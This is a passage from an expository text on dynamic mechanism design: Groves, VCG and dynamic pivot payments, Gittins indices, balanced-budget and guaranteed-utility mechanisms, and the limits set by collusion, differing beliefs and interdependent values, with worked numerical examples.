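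Online VCG no longer ensures truthful reporting once an agent makes a second report. It charges an agent its reported value minus the contribution that the seller expected on arrival, which is $9-6=3$. If agent 1 has a value of 12 and reports it honestly, it pays $12-3=9$ and keeps 3. If it reports 9, it still gets the item but pays 6, so it keeps 6. The seller calculated the 3 before agent 1 learned its value, so the lie doesn't reduce it. Cavallo and colleagues conclude that payments designed for a single report on arrival do not keep agents truthful later, so they design payments for every period.

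### Paying every agent the others' rewards

In their model, each agent $i$ has its own MDP with a local state $s_i$, a set of actions and a nonnegative reward $r_i(s_i,a_i)$. The agents' actions can conflict, as when two cabs want the same client. The planner knows every agent's transition probabilities and reward function, but only the agent itself sees its current state. All agents share the discount factor $\gamma$. In each period $t$, the agents report their states $\hat s^t$, the planner carries out the joint action $a^t=\pi^*(\hat s^t)$, and the agents make or receive payments.

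*Sequential-Groves*, their first mechanism, applies the Groves payment with $h_i=0$ in every period:

$$p_i^t=-\sum_{j\neq i} r_j(\hat s_j^t,a_j^t)$$

Each agent receives the sum of the others' reported rewards in cash, on top of its own reward.

An agent that reports repeatedly can also react to what has happened, so an equilibrium must specify behaviour after every history, including those in which somebody lied. In a *Markov perfect equilibrium*, each agent's strategy depends only on its current state, and no agent can gain by changing its strategy after any history if the others keep to theirs. The full definition also requires agents to update their beliefs about one another by Bayes' rule, but those beliefs don't affect the result here, because honesty is best whatever the others' states are.

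The proof that honest reporting is such an equilibrium uses the one-deviation principle. When future rewards are discounted and bounded, an agent that cannot gain from a single lie followed by honesty cannot gain from a longer series of lies either. So suppose that the others are honest, and that agent $i$ will be honest from the next period on. If its report today leads the planner to choose joint action $a$, its expected payoff is

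$$r_i(s_i,a_i)+\sum_{j\neq i}r_j(s_j,a_j)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')$$

The last term contains the whole system value $V^*$ because, from tomorrow, agent $i$ will again collect its own rewards plus everybody else's. This expression is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. If agent $i$ reports truthfully, the planner knows the true state, and $\pi^*$ chooses the action that maximises the expression in that state. Earlier lies do not matter because the planner acts only on current reports.

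The argument assumes that the other agents will report honestly from now on. If another driver misreports his position, the planner optimises for the wrong state, and an honest driver might do better by distorting her own report to compensate. In their survey *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, Bergemann and Välimäki (2017) point out that efficient mechanisms for changing information do not generally make truth-telling a dominant strategy, whereas the one-off Groves payment does.

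No agent can lose under Sequential-Groves, since its reward and the payments it receives are both at least zero. But the planner must pay out, in expectation, $n-1$ times the system value, $(n-1)V^*(s^0)$, where $s^0$ is the initial joint state. The same is true in the one-off case with $h_i=0$. A dispatcher whose ten cabs make a total profit of 1,000 would have to pay them another 9,000.

### A charge that no report can influence

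The one-off VCG mechanism recovers this money by charging each agent an amount that its own report cannot affect. That is harder to arrange over time, because an agent's report today changes today's action, which changes the states that everyone will be in tomorrow. *Sequential-VCG* avoids the problem by fixing the charge before anybody reports. The planner knows the models and the initial state, so it can compute $V^{\pi^*}_{-i}(s^0)$, the total that agents other than $i$ can expect under the optimal joint policy. Agent $i$ then pays

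$$p_i^t=(1-\gamma)\,V^{\pi^*}_{-i}(s^0)-\sum_{j\neq i} r_j(\hat s_j^t,a_j^t)$$

A constant instalment of $c$ per period has a present value of $c/(1-\gamma)$, which here equals $V^{\pi^*}_{-i}(s^0)$. Because the charge is constant, the earlier proof of truthfulness still holds. When agents report honestly, the charge equals the expected amount the agent receives, so each agent expects to keep only its own rewards and the planner expects to break even.

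The name is a little misleading, as Cavallo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The ordinary VCG charge is what the others could have had *without* agent $i$, but this charge is what they expect to get with agent $i$ present. An agent's expected payoff is therefore its own reward rather than its marginal contribution.

On average, the planner breaks even and agents avoid losses, but neither is guaranteed in every outcome. In the paper's example, agent 1 takes an action that leaves it earning either 1 or 0 in every later period, with equal probability. Agent 2 earns 0.4 per period regardless. Agent 1's expected reward is 0.5 per period, so agent 2's charge is 0.5, and agent 2 expects $0.4+0.5-0.5=0.4$ per period. If agent 1 turns out to earn nothing, agent 2 still owes the charge and gets $0.4+0-0.5=-0.1$ in every period from then on. Agent 2 would then like to leave, although lying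 would not help it.

Recalculating the charge once agent 1's bad luck is known would generally reward sabotage. An agent whose reports influence what happens to the others could steer them into a state with poor prospects and so reduce its own future charge. Cavallo and colleagues allow the planner to start afresh only from a state it knows without relying on reports. For example, if all the cabs return to the depot overnight, drivers can sign up again each morning on new terms. A planner that can inspect the agents from time to time can likewise set new terms after each inspection.

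### One action per period: the Gittins index

Computing $\pi^*$ for many agents is usually infeasible, but it becomes manageable when only one agent can act in each period and the others' states don't change while they wait. Cavallo and colleagues give the example of a server that works on one client's job at a time. Each job's MDP is then a Markov chain, because the only decision is whether to run the job.

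John Gittins showed in the 1970s that the planner can score each chain separately and always run the one with the highest score. The score, now called the *Gittins index*, is

$$G_i(s_i)=\max_{\tau\ge 1}\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t r_i(s_i^t)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t\big]}$$

where $\tau$ is a rule for when to stop running the chain. The index is the highest constant rent per period that somebody would pay to run the chain if they could stop whenever they liked.

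Suppose, for example, that a regulator can assign a radio licence to one firm per period, with $\gamma=0.9$. An incumbent earns 0.6 in every period it holds the licence, so its index is 0.6. A start-up has an untested service that will earn either 1 or 0 in every period, with equal probability, and it finds out which by holding the licence once. The start-up's best stopping rule is to stop after one period if the service fails and otherwise continue for ever. Its expected discounted reward is $0.5+0.5\times 9=5$, because a reward of 1 in every period from the second onward is worth 9 today. Its expected discounted running time is $1+0.5\times 9=5.5$. The index is $5/5.5$, or about 0.91, so the start-up should go first even though it expects to earn only 0.5 in the first period. This policy has a system value of 7.7, of which the start-up can expect 5 and the incumbent 2.7. Leaving the licence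 with the incumbent for ever would yield 6.

For $n$ chains with $k$ states each, the planner can find all the indices by solving $n\cdot k$ small problems with $k$ states, instead of one problem with $k^n$ states. The indices determine which chain to run, but they don't give the policy's value, which the planner needs to set the charges. In *Sequential-Gittins-VCG*, the planner therefore estimates the charges by simulating the policy from the initial state. Even a single simulated run gives an unbiased estimate, so the incentives hold for any number of runs. Extra runs only make the charges less variable.

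The agents can also share the computing. In *Distributed-Gittins-VCG*, each agent calculates the indices of its own chain and reports them along with its state. An agent's charge must not depend on its own calculations, so for each agent the planner runs a separate set of simulations without that agent. The charge is then the ordinary VCG charge, so the planner expects a surplus rather than to break even, as it does under Sequential-Gittins-VCG.

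### Learning together which option is best

The start-up's state in the licence example is a state of knowledge: untested, known to work or known to fail. The same idea applies to the *multi-armed bandit*, the standard model of choosing among options with unknown payoffs, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines. Each machine, or arm, pays at a fixed but unknown rate, and the gambler must decide how long to keep exploring. The state of an arm is what the gambler has learned about it. If every success rate seemed equally likely at first, an arm that has paid once in three pulls will pay on the next pull with probability 2/5. The result of that pull then moves the arm to a new state. Choosing the arm with the highest Gittins index at each pull is optimal.

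Cavallo and colleagues give each arm to a different agent, who alone sees the arm's results and wants the planner to pull it every time. Under their *Learning-Gittins-VCG* mechanism, the agents report their initial beliefs and then, in every period, each arm's current state and index. The planner pulls the arm with the highest reported index. To set agent $i$'s charge, the planner also keeps simulating what would have happened without $i$, and asks the other agents for the indices the simulation requires. Honest reporting is a Markov perfect equilibrium and produces optimal learning, and the planner need not know the agents' models in advance.

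Some of the incentives are weak. The choice of arm depends only on the reported indices, so agents are indifferent about how they report their states. The planner can fix this with random consistency checks and a fine. Agents' payoffs also don't depend on the indices they supply for simulations that leave out another agent. Careless reports of these indices would make the simulated policy suboptimal and the charges too low, which could leave the planner with a deficit. When the initial beliefs are vague, a simulated charge may be little better than a random guess at the correct one, and an agent could lose a lot of money before the truth is known.

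### The dynamic pivot mechanism

Bergemann and Välimäki (2010), in *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism*, found a way to base the charge on the current state without rewarding sabotage. (The "pivot mechanism" is another name for the one-off VCG mechanism.) Agent $i$'s marginal contribution in state $s$ is

$$M_i(s)=V^*(s)-V^*(s_{-i})$$

where $V^*(s_{-i})$ is the best total that the others could reach from now on without agent $i$. The mechanism pays this contribution out bit by bit. The *flow marginal contribution* $m_i(s)$ is the part that belongs to the current period:

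$$m_i(s)=M_i(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[M_i(s')\big]$$

with $s'$ the next state under the optimal policy. An agent whose payoff in every period is $m_i$ will, from any point onward, expect a total of exactly $M_i$. The payment that achieves this is the agent's reward minus $m_i$. Substituting the definitions gives

$$p_i(s)=V^*(s_{-i})-\Big(\sum_{j\neq i}r_j(s_j,a^*)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s'_{-i})\mid a^*\big]\Big)$$

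where $a^*$ is the optimal joint action. The bracket is what the others would get if agent $i$ took part today and then disappeared. The payment is thus the loss that one more period of the agent's presence causes the others, including any damage to their prospects.

To check the incentives, suppose that agent $i$ expects to receive its marginal contribution from tomorrow on, and that its report today leads to action $a$. Today it gets $r_i(s_i,a)$ and makes the payment above with $a$ in place of $a^*$. From tomorrow it expects $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^*(s')-V^*(s'_{-i})\mid a]$. When these are added up, the two terms in $V^*(s'_{-i})$ cancel:

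$$\sum_j r_j(s_j,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s')\mid a\big]-V^*(s_{-i})$$

The first two terms are again the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, and the agent's report cannot change the third. The cancellation also explains why an agent gains nothing by sabotaging the others. Pushing them into a bad state lowers its later charges by the same amount that it must pay now for the damage.

Honest reporting is best for each agent here whatever the history and the others' current states, as long as the others also report honestly. Bergemann and Välimäki call this *periodic* ex post incentive compatibility because it only covers information up to the present period. An agent may later learn something that makes it wish it had reported differently.

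Participation is voluntary at every point. An agent that leaves gets whatever it gains from the policy that is best for the others. The planner could have followed that policy with the agent still present, so $V^*(s)$ is at least $V^*(s_{-i})$ plus that gain. The agent's marginal contribution is therefore at least what it would get by leaving. In the example where agent 2 ended up at −0.1, the dynamic pivot mechanism would charge agent 2 nothing if its presence makes no difference to agent 1, so it would keep its 0.4 per period.

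As with one-off VCG, the designer does not run a deficit in any period if the other agents could take all the same actions without agent $i$. The designer also needs to commit only to the current period's payments, which is less than a scheme that settles accounts later would require.

### Leasing the licence

Bergemann and Välimäki apply the mechanism to an object that bidders lease repeatedly, where only the current holder learns more about its value. If bidder $i$ wins this period, the others earn nothing and learn nothing, so their prospects tomorrow are the same as today. The loss to them is one period's delay:

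$$p_i=V^*(s_{-i})-\gamma V^*(s_{-i})=(1-\gamma)\,V^*(s_{-i})$$

Losing bidders pay nothing, because the licence would have gone to the same winner without them.

In the example, the start-up has the highest index and wins the first period. Without the start-up, the incumbent would hold the licence for ever, which is worth 6, so the start-up pays $0.1\times 6=0.6$. It expects to earn only 0.5 in that period, so it takes an expected loss of 0.1 to find out whether its service works. If the service works, the start-up keeps the licence and makes $1-0.6=0.4$ in every later period. If it doesn't, the licence passes to the incumbent, who pays nothing because the start-up no longer has any use for it. The start-up's expected payoff is $-0.1+0.5\times 9\times 0.4=1.7$, which equals its marginal contribution, $7.7-6$. The incumbent's expected payoff is 2.7, which also equals its marginal contribution,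 $7.7-5$, and the regulator collects the remaining 3.3.

A start-up whose service fails has paid 0.6 for nothing. It does not get the money back, but it has no reason to leave, because it will never have to pay again. Voluntary participation at every point depends only on future gains and losses.

With two bidders, the winner pays the other's current expected value, as in an ordinary second-price auction, although the winner need not be the bidder with the higher current value. The price changes if there is a third bidder, say a second start-up just like the first. Without the first start-up, the regulator could try the second and fall back on the incumbent, and that plan is worth 7.7. The first start-up therefore pays 0.77 per period, which is more than either rival expects to earn, because the 7.7 includes the value of being able to switch between them. The price doesn't depend on what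 the winner has learned about itself, so it stays constant while the same bidder holds the licence.

Running a rising-price auction in every period can be inefficient, as Bergemann and Välimäki show with a shared facility that handles one job per period. In numbers that fit their example, bidder 1 has a new job worth 3 in every period, bidder 2 has a single job worth 2, and the discount factor is $\gamma=0.9$. Always serving bidder 1 yields 30, while serving bidder 2 first yields $2+27=29$. But bidder 2 expects never to win, so it is willing to bid up to 2 every time. Bidder 1 would make $3-2=1$ per period by outbidding it forever, for a total of 10. If bidder 1 lets bidder 2 win once, it has the facility to itself from then on at no charge, which is worth 27. Bidder 1 therefore lets bidder 2 win first, and the total value falls by 1. The dynamic pivot mechanism charges bidder 1 only the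 value lost by delaying bidder 2's job by one period, which is $0.1\times 2=0.2$ each period, so bidder 1 makes 28 by winning every period, as efficiency requires.

### How much freedom the designer has

Payments can be timed in many ways without affecting anyone's incentives, provided their present value is the same. Bergemann and Välimäki narrow the choice to one mechanism by adding two conditions. *Efficient exit* requires that an agent who can no longer affect any decision neither pays nor receives anything. *Diverse preferences* requires each agent's possible types to include one with no interest in any action, now or later, and types that care about only one particular action, only today, with any value. Under these conditions, the dynamic pivot mechanism is the only efficient mechanism that satisfies the periodic ex post conditions for truthfulness and participation.

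The proof relies mainly on agents who care only about today. If a mechanism charged less than the pivot price now and recovered the difference later, such an agent could cause a loss to the others, pay too little for it and owe nothing afterwards. If it instead charged more now and refunded the difference later, an agent of this kind who valued today's action at slightly more than the pivot price would lose by taking part.

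Without the efficient exit and participation conditions, a larger family of mechanisms is possible. Cavallo, in *Efficiency and Redistribution in Dynamic Mechanism Design*, and Yoon (2021), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, prove that an efficient mechanism is truthful in the ex post sense exactly when it has a dynamic Groves form. In this form, each agent receives, over time, the others' expected value minus a term that its own report cannot affect. This extends the uniqueness result for one-off Groves payments, and as in that case, the designer can choose only the term that is subtracted.

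### Balancing the budget in every period

The regulator in the licence example collects 3.3 that the firms might prefer to keep. Susan Athey and Ilya Segal (2013) looked for a mechanism in which payments only move money among the agents. They start from the *team mechanism*, which makes every agent's payoff equal the system value, as in Sequential-Groves, but still needs someone to fund the payments. Bergemann and Välimäki note in their survey that the mechanism remains truthful when the agents' states are correlated, because every agent wants to maximize the same total.

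Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, and separately Kenneth Arrow, solved the one-off version of this problem in 1979. Their mechanism pays an agent the average effect of its report on the others, calculated from the known distribution of their types, instead of the actual effect. Another agent provides the money and cannot influence the amount.

Csóka and Viczián (2026), in *Risk-minimizing GUE-implementations of truthful reporting in a Dynamic Social Choice Problem*, illustrate the mechanism with two farmers deciding who gets a calf. Each farmer's value for the calf is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the higher report wins. If one farmer reports $x$ and the other reports honestly, the other's expected value is $(1-x^2)/2$. Each farmer receives this amount for their own report and pays the corresponding amount for the other's, so reporting $x$ costs a farmer $x^2/2$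 more than reporting zero. A farmer with value $\theta$ who reports $x$ wins with probability $x$, and $\theta x-x^2/2$ is largest at $x=\theta$, so it is best to report honestly.

This works only if neither farmer knows the other's report. Suppose a farmer with a value of 0.5 learns that the other has reported 0.6. Raising his own report to 0.61 costs him an extra 0.06 and wins him a calf worth 0.5, which should have gone to the other farmer. Payments based on averages give the right incentive only to an agent who knows nothing beyond those averages. In a sequential problem, agents learn about one another from past reports and decisions, so a mechanism that simply adds up average effects over the whole future is no longer truthful.

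Athey and Segal's *balanced team mechanism* pays agents for news. In each period, agent $i$ receives the change that its latest report makes to the forecast of the others' value:

$$g_i^t=\mathbb{E}\big[V^{\pi^*}_{-i}(s^t)\mid \hat s^{t-1},\hat s_i^t\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[V^{\pi^*}_{-i}(s^t)\mid \hat s^{t-1}\big]$$

Both forecasts use all reports from the previous period, and the first also uses agent $i$'s new report. Another agent pays this amount, so the budget balances exactly. For example, if agents $1,\dots,n$ are arranged in a circle, each agent $i$ can pay $g_{i+1}^t$ to the next agent, which makes its net payment $p_i^t=g_{i+1}^t-g_i^t$.

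Two facts make the mechanism truthful. First, if agent $i$'s neighbour is honest, its news is on average neither better nor worse than forecast, so $g_{i+1}$ averages zero whatever agent $i$ reports. Agent $i$, who funds this payment, therefore can't gain by manipulating it. Second, the forecast of the others' value changes with both agent $i$'s reports and the others' own reports, but the changes caused by the others' reports average zero if they are honest. Over time, agent $i$'s expected total receipts therefore equal the value the others actually get minus the planner's initial forecast of that value. The agent ends up with the system value minus a constant, as under any Groves payment.

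Both steps require that the agents' states evolve independently, given the planner's actions. If agent $i$'s state were informative about its neighbour's next state, agent $i$ could predict that next state better than the planner can, and would no longer expect the payments it funds to average zero.

In the licence example, the start-up holds the licence first and then reports whether its service works. Before that report, the incumbent has an even chance of holding the licence for ever, so its forecast value, measured from the second period, is 3. If the start-up reports success, that value falls to zero and the start-up pays the incumbent 3. If it reports failure, the value rises to 6 and the incumbent pays the start-up 3. A successful start-up therefore gets $10-3=7$ by telling the truth and would get 3 by claiming failure, while a failed one gets 3 by telling the truth and would lose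 3 by claiming success. The regulator collects nothing, so the firms share the whole 7.7, of which the start-up expects 5 and the incumbent 2.7.

Bergemann and Välimäki note in their survey that the balanced mechanism cannot in general satisfy individual rationality, which requires that every agent be willing to participate, because doing so would contradict the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. That theorem rules out efficient trade between a buyer and a seller with private values if the budget must balance and both must be willing to join. Athey and Segal obtain voluntary participation only under further conditions, including that agents are patient.

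A long relationship can ease this conflict. Yoon studies a buyer and a seller who can trade one unit in each period. The dynamic pivot mechanism gives each of them the full gain from trade and so, like one-off VCG, runs a deficit. Suppose there are two periods, no discounting, and values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The deficit averages 1/6 per period, or 1/3 in total. If the values are redrawn each period, even a buyer or seller with nothing to gain in the first period expects to gain 1/6 in the second. The designer can therefore charge each an entry fee of 1/6, and the two fees exactly cover the deficit. If the values never change, a buyer with value 0 expects no gain in either period and will not pay a fee, so the deficit remains.

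Over an infinite horizon, Yoon finds that entry fees can cover the expected deficit if the agents are patient enough and their values are not too persistent. When each value is 0 or 1 and stays the same each period with probability $\alpha$, the discount factor $\gamma$ must be at least $1/(3-2\alpha)$, or about 0.83 for $\alpha=0.9$. These fees balance the budget only in expectation. *Efficiency with(out) intermediation* (2022) derives the conditions under which repeated trade can be efficient with a budget that balances in every outcome, and considers how an intermediary who supplies liquidity can help.

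The balanced mechanism has another drawback when there are more than two agents. According to Csóka and Viczián, all its Bayes-Nash equilibria are efficient and give the agents the same payoffs when there are two agents, but this is not true in general for three or more. If agents then successively rule out strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, they may even eliminate every efficient outcome. Csóka and Viczián study an alternative, the Guaranteed Utility Mechanism, which balances the budget and lets each agent secure a specific expected payoff whatever the others do. These guaranteed payoffs add up to the highest possible expected system value.

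The table compares the four main mechanisms. All of them assume that agents share a discount factor and value only their own rewards and money, and that the planner knows how each agent's state evolves.

| Mechanism | Equilibrium in which agents are truthful | Participation | Budget | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential-Groves | Markov perfect | No agent ever loses | The designer pays $(n-1)V^*(s^0)$ in expectation (7.7 in the licence example) | Rewards are never negative |
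| Sequential-VCG | Markov perfect | No agent expects to lose at the start, but some may later want to leave | Balances in expectation over the whole run | The planner knows the initial state; rewards are never negative |
| Dynamic pivot | Periodic ex post | No agent expects to gain by leaving, after any history | Never a deficit if the others have the same options without the agent (a surplus of 3.3 in the licence example); a deficit in two-sided trade | States evolve independently |
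| Balanced team | Bayes-Nash | Not guaranteed | Balances exactly in every period | States evolve independently |

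## When truthful reporting is in an agent's interest, and when it is not

One-off VCG makes honesty a dominant strategy, but most mechanisms for sequential decisions make it best only if the others are honest too. They also assume that all agents agree about the probabilities and are equally patient, and they make several other assumptions that often don't hold in practice.

### How one lie makes another profitable

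Suppose a seller must allocate one item in period 1 or period 2, with no discounting. Agent 1 values it at 6 in either period. Agent 2 will learn in period 2 whether its value is 10 or 0, which are equally likely. The best policy is to wait until period 2, then sell to agent 2 if its value is 10 and to agent 1 if it is 0.

Under the dynamic pivot mechanism, agent 1 pays nothing while the seller waits. Period 2 is then an ordinary second-price auction, which agent 1 wins half of the time at a price of zero, so it gains 3 on average by reporting honestly. Agent 1 could instead claim that it needs the item immediately. The seller would then give it the item in period 1 and charge it 5, agent 2's average loss, leaving agent 1 with a net gain of 1.

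Now suppose agent 2 always reports 10, whatever its true value. Agent 1 never gets the item if it reports honestly, so it does better by claiming to be in a hurry.

| Agent 1's expected payoff | Agent 2 is honest | Agent 2 always reports 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 is honest | 3 | 0 |
| Agent 1 claims to need the item immediately | 1 | 1 |

The seller waits because it expects to learn something useful in period 2, and agent 2's behaviour makes that expectation false. A one-off auction requires no such expectation. Agent 1's lie raises the system value from 5 to 6 by keeping the item from agent 2, which values it at only 5 on average. Agent 2 has no good reason for its behaviour, since half of the time it pays 6 for something worthless, but a dominant strategy must be best even against foolish or spiteful rivals.

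Truthful reporting can also stop being a dominant strategy without any forecast, if agents see one another's reports. Parkes illustrates this with the version of Jane's ice cream auction that charges each winner the lowest bid that would have won during their stay. Suppose the third buyer, whose value is 60, can see earlier bids, and bids 1,000 if somebody has bid 100 but 60 otherwise. The first buyer then pays 80, the second buyer's bid, after honestly bidding 100, but only 60 after bidding 90. Honesty is still the best reply to honest rivals, and keeping the bids secret makes it a dominant strategy again.

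### A mechanism that guarantees each agent's payoff

In the seller's example, the agent who lies first gains nothing by it. *A Robust Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (Csóka, 2021) gives an example in which two agents both gain by lying under Athey and Segal's balanced team mechanism. An agent called Green would bear a cost of 6 if a project went ahead. Blue and Red each value the project at 4 if their own type is high and at 1 if it is low, so the project should go ahead only if both types are high. Several bystanders have no stake in the project but help to fund the payments.

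Suppose Blue and Red learn their types just before round 2. In round 1, each reports the probability that its type is high, and the truthful report is 1/2. If both types are high, Red gains 4 from the project and Green loses 6, so everyone except Blue loses a net 2. The mechanism therefore charges Blue for raising its reported probability, at a rate of 2 times Red's reported probability from the previous round.

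If Red reported 1/2 in round 1, claiming to be high instead of low costs Blue 1 in round 2. A low Blue would get a project worth 1 to it with probability 1/2, so it does not gain by lying. But if Red falsely reported 0, Blue pays nothing for the claim and will say it is high whatever its type. Red also gains, because the project now goes ahead whenever Red is high, and its expected payoff rises from 1 to 2. If both agents report 0 in round 1 and "high" in round 2, the project always goes ahead. Each agent then expects almost 3 when there are many bystanders, while the group as a whole loses 1 on average.

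Csóka repairs the mechanism with two changes. First, the planner processes the reports one at a time and calculates the effect of each one given the reports already processed, including those from the current round. Second, when a report changes another agent's expected payoff, that agent pays the amount it gains or receives the amount it loses. If Blue's report raises Red's expected payoff by 15 and lowers Green's by 5, Red pays 15, Green receives 5 and Blue receives the remaining 10. In the balanced team mechanism, the other agents would each pay an equal share of Blue's 10.

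Each agent is now insured against the others' reports, because a payment cancels any effect those reports have on its prospects. This is the Guaranteed Utility Mechanism that Csóka and Viczián study. Csóka (2026), in *From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism*, illustrates the guarantee with three agents who decide on a joint project. Each agent values the project at −6 or 10, with equal probability, so it should go ahead if at least two of them value it at 10. The highest possible expected total is 9, or 3 per agent. The table gives an honest agent's payoff, averaged over its own two possible values, for each combination of reports from the other two.

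| Payment rule | Others report 10 and 10 | Others report 10 and −6 | Others report −6 and −6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effects (the one-off form of the balanced team mechanism) | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Guaranteed utility | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Under the average-effects rule, two agents with values of −6 and 10 can gain by both reporting 10. Their joint payoff rises from 1 to 6 if the third agent reports −6, and from 3 to 4 if it reports 10. Under the guaranteed-utility rule, an honest third agent always expects 3, so the other two can never expect more than 6 between them, which they already get by being honest.

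The guarantee holds only if each agent's new information is independent of everything the others know when that agent reports, and if the planner knows every agent's initial type. Csóka notes that the exact result fails under even small departures from independence.

### Equilibria in which agents lie

A truthful mechanism may have other equilibria in which agents lie. Csóka gives an example for the second-price auction. Agent 1's value is 0 or 2, and agent 2's is 1 or 3. Suppose agent 1 always reports 0 and agent 2 always reports 3. Agent 2 wins every time and pays nothing. Agent 1 could win only by paying 3 for something worth at most 2 to it, so neither agent gains by changing its report. Yet when the values are 2 and 1, the item goes to agent 2, who values it less.

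One can dismiss this equilibrium because honesty is never worse for either agent, whatever the other does, and is sometimes better. That argument does not apply to most sequential mechanisms. Csóka, Liu and colleagues show in *A collusion-proof dynamic mechanism* that under the dynamic pivot mechanism, as under the balanced team mechanism, only inefficient equilibria may remain if agents successively discard inferior strategies.

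Guaranteed payoffs solve this problem too. In the three-agent project, each agent gets at least 3 in any equilibrium, because it could get 3 by reporting honestly. The total cannot exceed 9, so each agent gets exactly 3 and every equilibrium is efficient. Agents might still lie in some equilibria, but their lies don't reduce the total.

### Collusion and false identities

Even where honesty is a dominant strategy for each agent, a group may gain by lying together. In the earlier auction of items A and B, bidders 1 and 2 each wanted one item, valued at 6 and 5, and bidder 3 valued the pair at 9. Bidders 1 and 2 won and paid 4 and 3. If they both report 9 instead, they pay nothing. Without bidder 1, the best total for the others is 9. With bidder 1 present, the others still get 9, all of it from bidder 2's inflated report. Bidder 1 therefore seems to cause the others no loss, and neither does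 bidder 2, by the same calculation.

A single bidder can do this by registering twice. Suppose bidder 3 faces only one rival, who values the pair at 6 and should lose. The rival enters under two names, one bidding 9 for A and the other bidding 9 for B, and gets both items free. The system value falls from 9 to 6.

Verified identities prevent the second trick but not the first. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved a limit that Deckelbaum and Micali (2016), in *Collusion, efficiency, and dominant strategies*, restate for auctions of several units: if bidders report only their own valuations, no dominant-strategy mechanism can both resist collusion and guarantee efficiency. Jing Chen and Silvio Micali got around this result by letting bidders report slightly more information. *From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism* shows that when winners pay their own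 bids, bidders who enter separately and coordinate in secret get nothing they could not get by bidding openly as a consortium. In the example, the rival's two names would have to bid more than 9 in total and then pay it. But bidders in these auctions no longer have a reason to report their true values.

The Guaranteed Utility Mechanism avoids Green and Laffont's result by giving up dominant strategies and relying on known probabilities. It protects honest agents against any coalition. However, its guarantees apply only to a fixed list of agents whose initial types the planner knows, so it does not by itself keep out fake agents.

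### Different beliefs and different patience

An agent that disagrees with the planner's forecast may have a reason to lie even if all the others are honest. In the seller's example, suppose agent 1 believes that agent 2 will have a value of 10 with probability 0.9 instead of 1/2. Agent 1 then expects to earn $0.1\times 6=0.6$ by being honest, but it earns 1 for certain by claiming to be in a hurry. It expects to earn more by lying whenever it believes this probability is above 5/6. If the seller's forecast is correct, the lie lowers the expected system value from 8 to 6.

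A designer can avoid relying on a shared forecast by asking each agent for its own. In *Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* (Csóka, 2025), each agent first reports its initial type, which may be the probability distribution of its future values, and the planner then runs the Guaranteed Utility Mechanism on those reports. In one example, three agents compete for an item. The first agent's value is uniformly distributed between 2 and 14, the second's between 5 and 11, and the third's is always 8. Each is guaranteed the payoff it would expect if all three agents had its distribution, which is about 3.67, 3.17 and 2.67 respectively. The guarantees total 9.5, slightly less than the expected 9.94 from an efficient allocation. Agents may still misreport their distributions to get more of the difference, but in equilibrium the expected total cannot fall below the sum of the guarantees.

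Differences in patience can undermine truthful reporting because most payments compensate agents for future effects. Suppose a bidder with a value of 6 faces a rival who has reported 10, and the winner pays the loser's bid one period later. If the bidder values money a period away half as much as money now, paying 10 later is equivalent to paying 5 now, so it will bid above 10 to win.

For this reason, Parkes extends dynamic VCG to an infinite horizon only for agents who share a discount factor. If the factors differ but are public, the planner can adapt Sequential-Groves by multiplying agent $j$'s reward in period $t$ by $(\gamma_j/\gamma_i)^t$ before paying it to agent $i$. After agent $i$ discounts the payment, it is worth $\gamma_j^t$ times the reward, which is what the reward is worth to agent $j$. These payments can grow very large. With factors of 0.95 and 0.9, the less patient agent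 receives about 15 times the other's reward after 50 periods. If the factors are private, every agent also has an incentive to claim to be less patient than it is, since that increases its payments.

### Limits on money and on promises

In the licence example, the start-up pays 0.6 for a first period in which it expects to earn only 0.5. A start-up with no cash or credit cannot do this, however good its prospects. The licence then stays with the incumbent, and the system value is 6 instead of 7.7.

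Agents who can pay may still dislike risk, and the formulas don't account for this. Csóka and Viczián look for the payments that make agents' payoffs least variable while keeping the guarantees. With three farmers competing for a calf, the variances of their payoffs sum to 0.145 under the average-effects rule and 0.032 under the best rule. The payments must vary more to achieve this, and their total variance rises from 0.161 to 0.265.

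If agents have no money, the designer can use future decisions instead of payments, so that an agent who gets what it wants today has a weaker claim tomorrow. *Dynamic Mechanisms without Money* (Guo and Hörner, 2015) finds the best such scheme for one agent whose value switches between two levels. The scheme's efficiency declines over time, unlike when the designer can use payments. *Robust Equilibria in Shared Resource Allocation via Strengthening Border's Theorem* (Lin, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) gives a mechanism for sharing an item repeatedly among several agents. Each agent has a natural strategy that protects it even if the others behave differently or collude, and together these strategies form a Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

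*Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* also includes a version without money, in which agents make virtual payments out of limited budgets. Over $T$ rounds, the agent whose value is always 8 is guaranteed $2.67\,T-5.86\sqrt{T}\ln T$. The second term is the loss from doing without money. It cancels the whole guarantee over 100 rounds, about 20% of it over 10,000 rounds, and 3% over a million. Csóka expects that better techniques can reduce this loss.

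A designer who may break its promises also weakens agents' incentive to report truthfully. For example, a seller who receives sealed bids of 10 and 6 can invent a third bid of 9 and charge the winner 9 instead of 6. An open auction with rising prices makes this fraud riskier, because a seller who bids against the last real bidder may end up keeping the item. With a suitable minimum price, and under standard assumptions about bidders' values, the seller does not gain on average by taking that risk.

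### When one agent's information matters to another

The mechanisms so far assume *private values*, meaning that each agent's payoff from a decision depends only on its own information. This assumption often fails when one agent knows more than another about the quality of something, and economists then call the values *interdependent*. Suppose that agent 1 knows whether a machine works but has no use for it. Agent 2 would gain 10 from receiving a working machine and lose 4 from receiving a broken one. A Groves payment pays agent 1 the value that agent 2 gets according to the reports, so agent 1 will say that the machine works and collect 10 whether it does or not.

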